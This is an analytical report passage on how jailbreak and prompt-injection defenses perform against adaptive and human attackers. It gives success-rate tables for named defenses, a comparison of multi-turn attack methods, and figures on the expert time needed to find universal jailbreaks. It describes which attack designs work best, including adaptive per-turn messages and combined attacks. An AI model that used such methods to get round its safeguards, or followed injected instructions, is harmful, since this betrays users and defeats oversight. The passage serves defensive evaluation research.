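| Test | What the attacker had | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | A range of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks | 3.8% on average |
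| Li and colleagues, automated | Six single-message attacks, combined | 8.3% |
| Li and colleagues, human | A chat window and 30 minutes per person | 51.7% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | An automated conversation of up to ten turns | 54.2% |
| Nasr and colleagues | A description of the defense and up to 160 scored attempts | 100% |
| Schwinn | Full access to the model | 100% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Bullwinkel's figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the others, except the original average, count requests on which the attacker succeeded at least once. Schwinn's attack requires access that customers of a hosted model do not have, and he cautions that his result may not apply to more realistic attackers. The increase from 3.8% to more than half, however, required only ordinary conversation.

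The remaining ten defenses target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, but these defenses use the same basic methods as jailbreak defenses. Two of them, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on attacks. StruQ failed in every case tested, and attack success against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% in a fixed test to 96% in the retest. Data Sentinel hides a secret in a test prompt to detect tampering. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, but attacks in the retest bypassed it every time.

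The researchers tested the other seven with an AI agent that handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings. The table gives their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fixed attack comes with the benchmark. The median number of attempts covers only successful attacks.

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median attempts | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
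| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

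MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely but failed against most adaptive ones. PIGuard did best, although the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Testing only with fixed attacks can also make an undefended model look safe. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time without any added defense, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases.

People were even more effective than automated attacks. In the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare them, contestants as a group succeeded in all 29, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. This is partly because hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the automated attack had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attack.

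Single submissions in the contest succeeded much less often. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the success rate per submission from 11.1% to 0.4%. An attacker would still probably succeed within a few hundred attempts. For some other defenses, submissions succeeded more often with the defense than without it, probably because contestants of different skill tried each challenge. The contest's scoring also required the agent to finish the user's own task, while the headline results counted any case where the agent carried out the attacker's task. That may be why a few challenges that contestants reportedly beat have a success rate of 0.0%.

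Nasr and colleagues argue that training against a fixed set of attacks fails in language models for the same reason it failed in image classifiers. For image classifiers, meaningful protection came from generating new attacks against the model during training. MTSA applies a similar principle to conversations by training an attacker and a target against each other in rounds, but it was not attacked in this retest.

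The study also did not test exchange classifiers. Most of the detectors it tested were small classifiers trained on known attack text, and the attacker could read their confidence scores. The best evidence on exchange classifiers remains Anthropic's own red-teaming, in which attackers found few serious vulnerabilities.

### How the attack's settings change the result

Retests of the same defense can give different results for reasons unrelated to the defense. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench, which splits five multi-turn attacks into interchangeable parts and runs them on 159 HarmBench requests under the same conditions.

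The table gives their results on GPT-5. In the "own settings" column, each attack uses its original judge and settings, with up to 50 exchanges. The limited budget allows ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Under the stricter judging, an attack counts as a success only if three judges agree.

| Attack | Own settings | Limited budget | Three judges | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
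| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack drops from strongest attack to third strongest, and its success rate falls by a factor of seven without any change to GPT-5. Crescendo rises from last to second. A developer who compared an undefended model under one set of conditions with a defended model under another could report a large improvement from a defense that does nothing. Even under matching conditions, a developer who chose Chain of Attack for its high published rate would be testing against one of the weaker attacks.

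Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between attacks to see which mattered most. The part that writes each message accounted for most of the variation in success, and the rules for revising failed messages and deciding when to continue had moderate effects. The two strongest attacks both write each message in response to the conversation so far. Testing a defense only on recorded conversations therefore leaves out the feature that seems to make these attacks effective.

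An attack that combined parts of two published attacks beat both on 19 of 21 models, and in some cases beat Crescendo by more than 20 points. A defense that resists each published attack separately may therefore still fail against a combination.

The benchmark did not vary the number of turns separately from the rest of the budget. The clearest evidence on the effect of turn count is still Rahman and colleagues' test, in which a safety-trained model held up well in two-turn conversations but failed in longer ones.

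### Expert time to find a universal jailbreak

When persistent attackers eventually break almost every system, their success rate doesn't show whether a system took ten minutes or a week to break. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found one in every system they tested, but the time needed is rising for certain models and categories of request.

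The UK government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time red-teamers needed to jailbreak a model rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. For example, if the older system took ten minutes, the newer one would take almost seven hours. A success rate measured with no time limit would be 100% for both, so it would not show the difference.

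The improvement is uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said that some companies' latest models took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Companies have concentrated on a subset of dangerous requests, and outside that subset a jailbreak could take about ten minutes. A model can therefore look robust in its developer's safety report while users post toxic output from it on the day of its release.

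The time experts take to break a system is an imperfect measure because it depends on who the experts are and what tools they have. Experts who have already broken one version may also break the next one faster. A single measurement from one team is a small sample, and if the testers run out of time before they break the system, the result is only a lower bound.

### When raising the attacker's cost is enough

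A defense that experts can break may still be useful if it makes attacks require much more effort. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They consider detectors a useful but limited part of a broader defense because they stop some unsophisticated attackers, but they do not regard a defense as secure if an attacker can break it with a day of ordinary computing. The two positions are compatible because the same defense can be adequate for a company that mainly needs protection from casual misuse but useless for one that needs protection from a well-funded group.

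Whether the extra cost protects anyone depends partly on how often attackers have to pay it. If finding a jailbreak takes D hours, n people use it, and each use takes another c hours, the average cost per person is

D/n + c

If an attacker spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and posts it online, and 1,000 people copy it, the search time averages about 25 seconds per user. Raising D therefore gives lasting protection only if attackers keep their jailbreaks private or the developer fixes them soon after they spread. A defense that raises c, for example by forcing attackers to rework the strategy for every question, remains useful even after a jailbreak is published.

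The company also has to be able to respond while the attacker is still trying. In Nasr's tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful attacks took a median of 13 attempts without a defense and 46 with PIGuard. If a company suspended accounts after 30 failed attempts, it would stop more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against the PIGuard system, but fewer than half of those against the undefended one. The extra attempts would matter much less if attackers could easily open new accounts, and not at all on an open model that they run themselves.

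Attackers can also switch to another model. If one company's model takes five hours to break and a competitor's takes 30 minutes, the stronger defense mostly sends attackers to the competitor, unless only the better-defended model can do what they need. The argument that defenses help by making attacks take longer is therefore most convincing for the most capable models, and for dangerous subjects where weaker models give poor answers. It is much less convincing for abusive text or simple scams, which many models can write.

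How much it helps to slow attackers down also depends on the harm they intend. A novice who wants help with a weapons project may need dozens of detailed answers, so an hour of work per answer would be a serious obstacle. Someone who wants a defamatory article needs only one success, and when Li's red-teamers succeeded, they usually did so in under 20 minutes.

Finally, the defense must not burden ordinary users more than attackers. PIGuard raised the median number of attempts by about 33, which a program can make in minutes, while the agent lost about half of its ability to complete ordinary tasks. Attackers also need less effort as programs take over the search. Anthropic's automated red-teaming already matches or beats its human contests in far less time, so a defense that delays attackers by hours today may delay those with similar tools much less.
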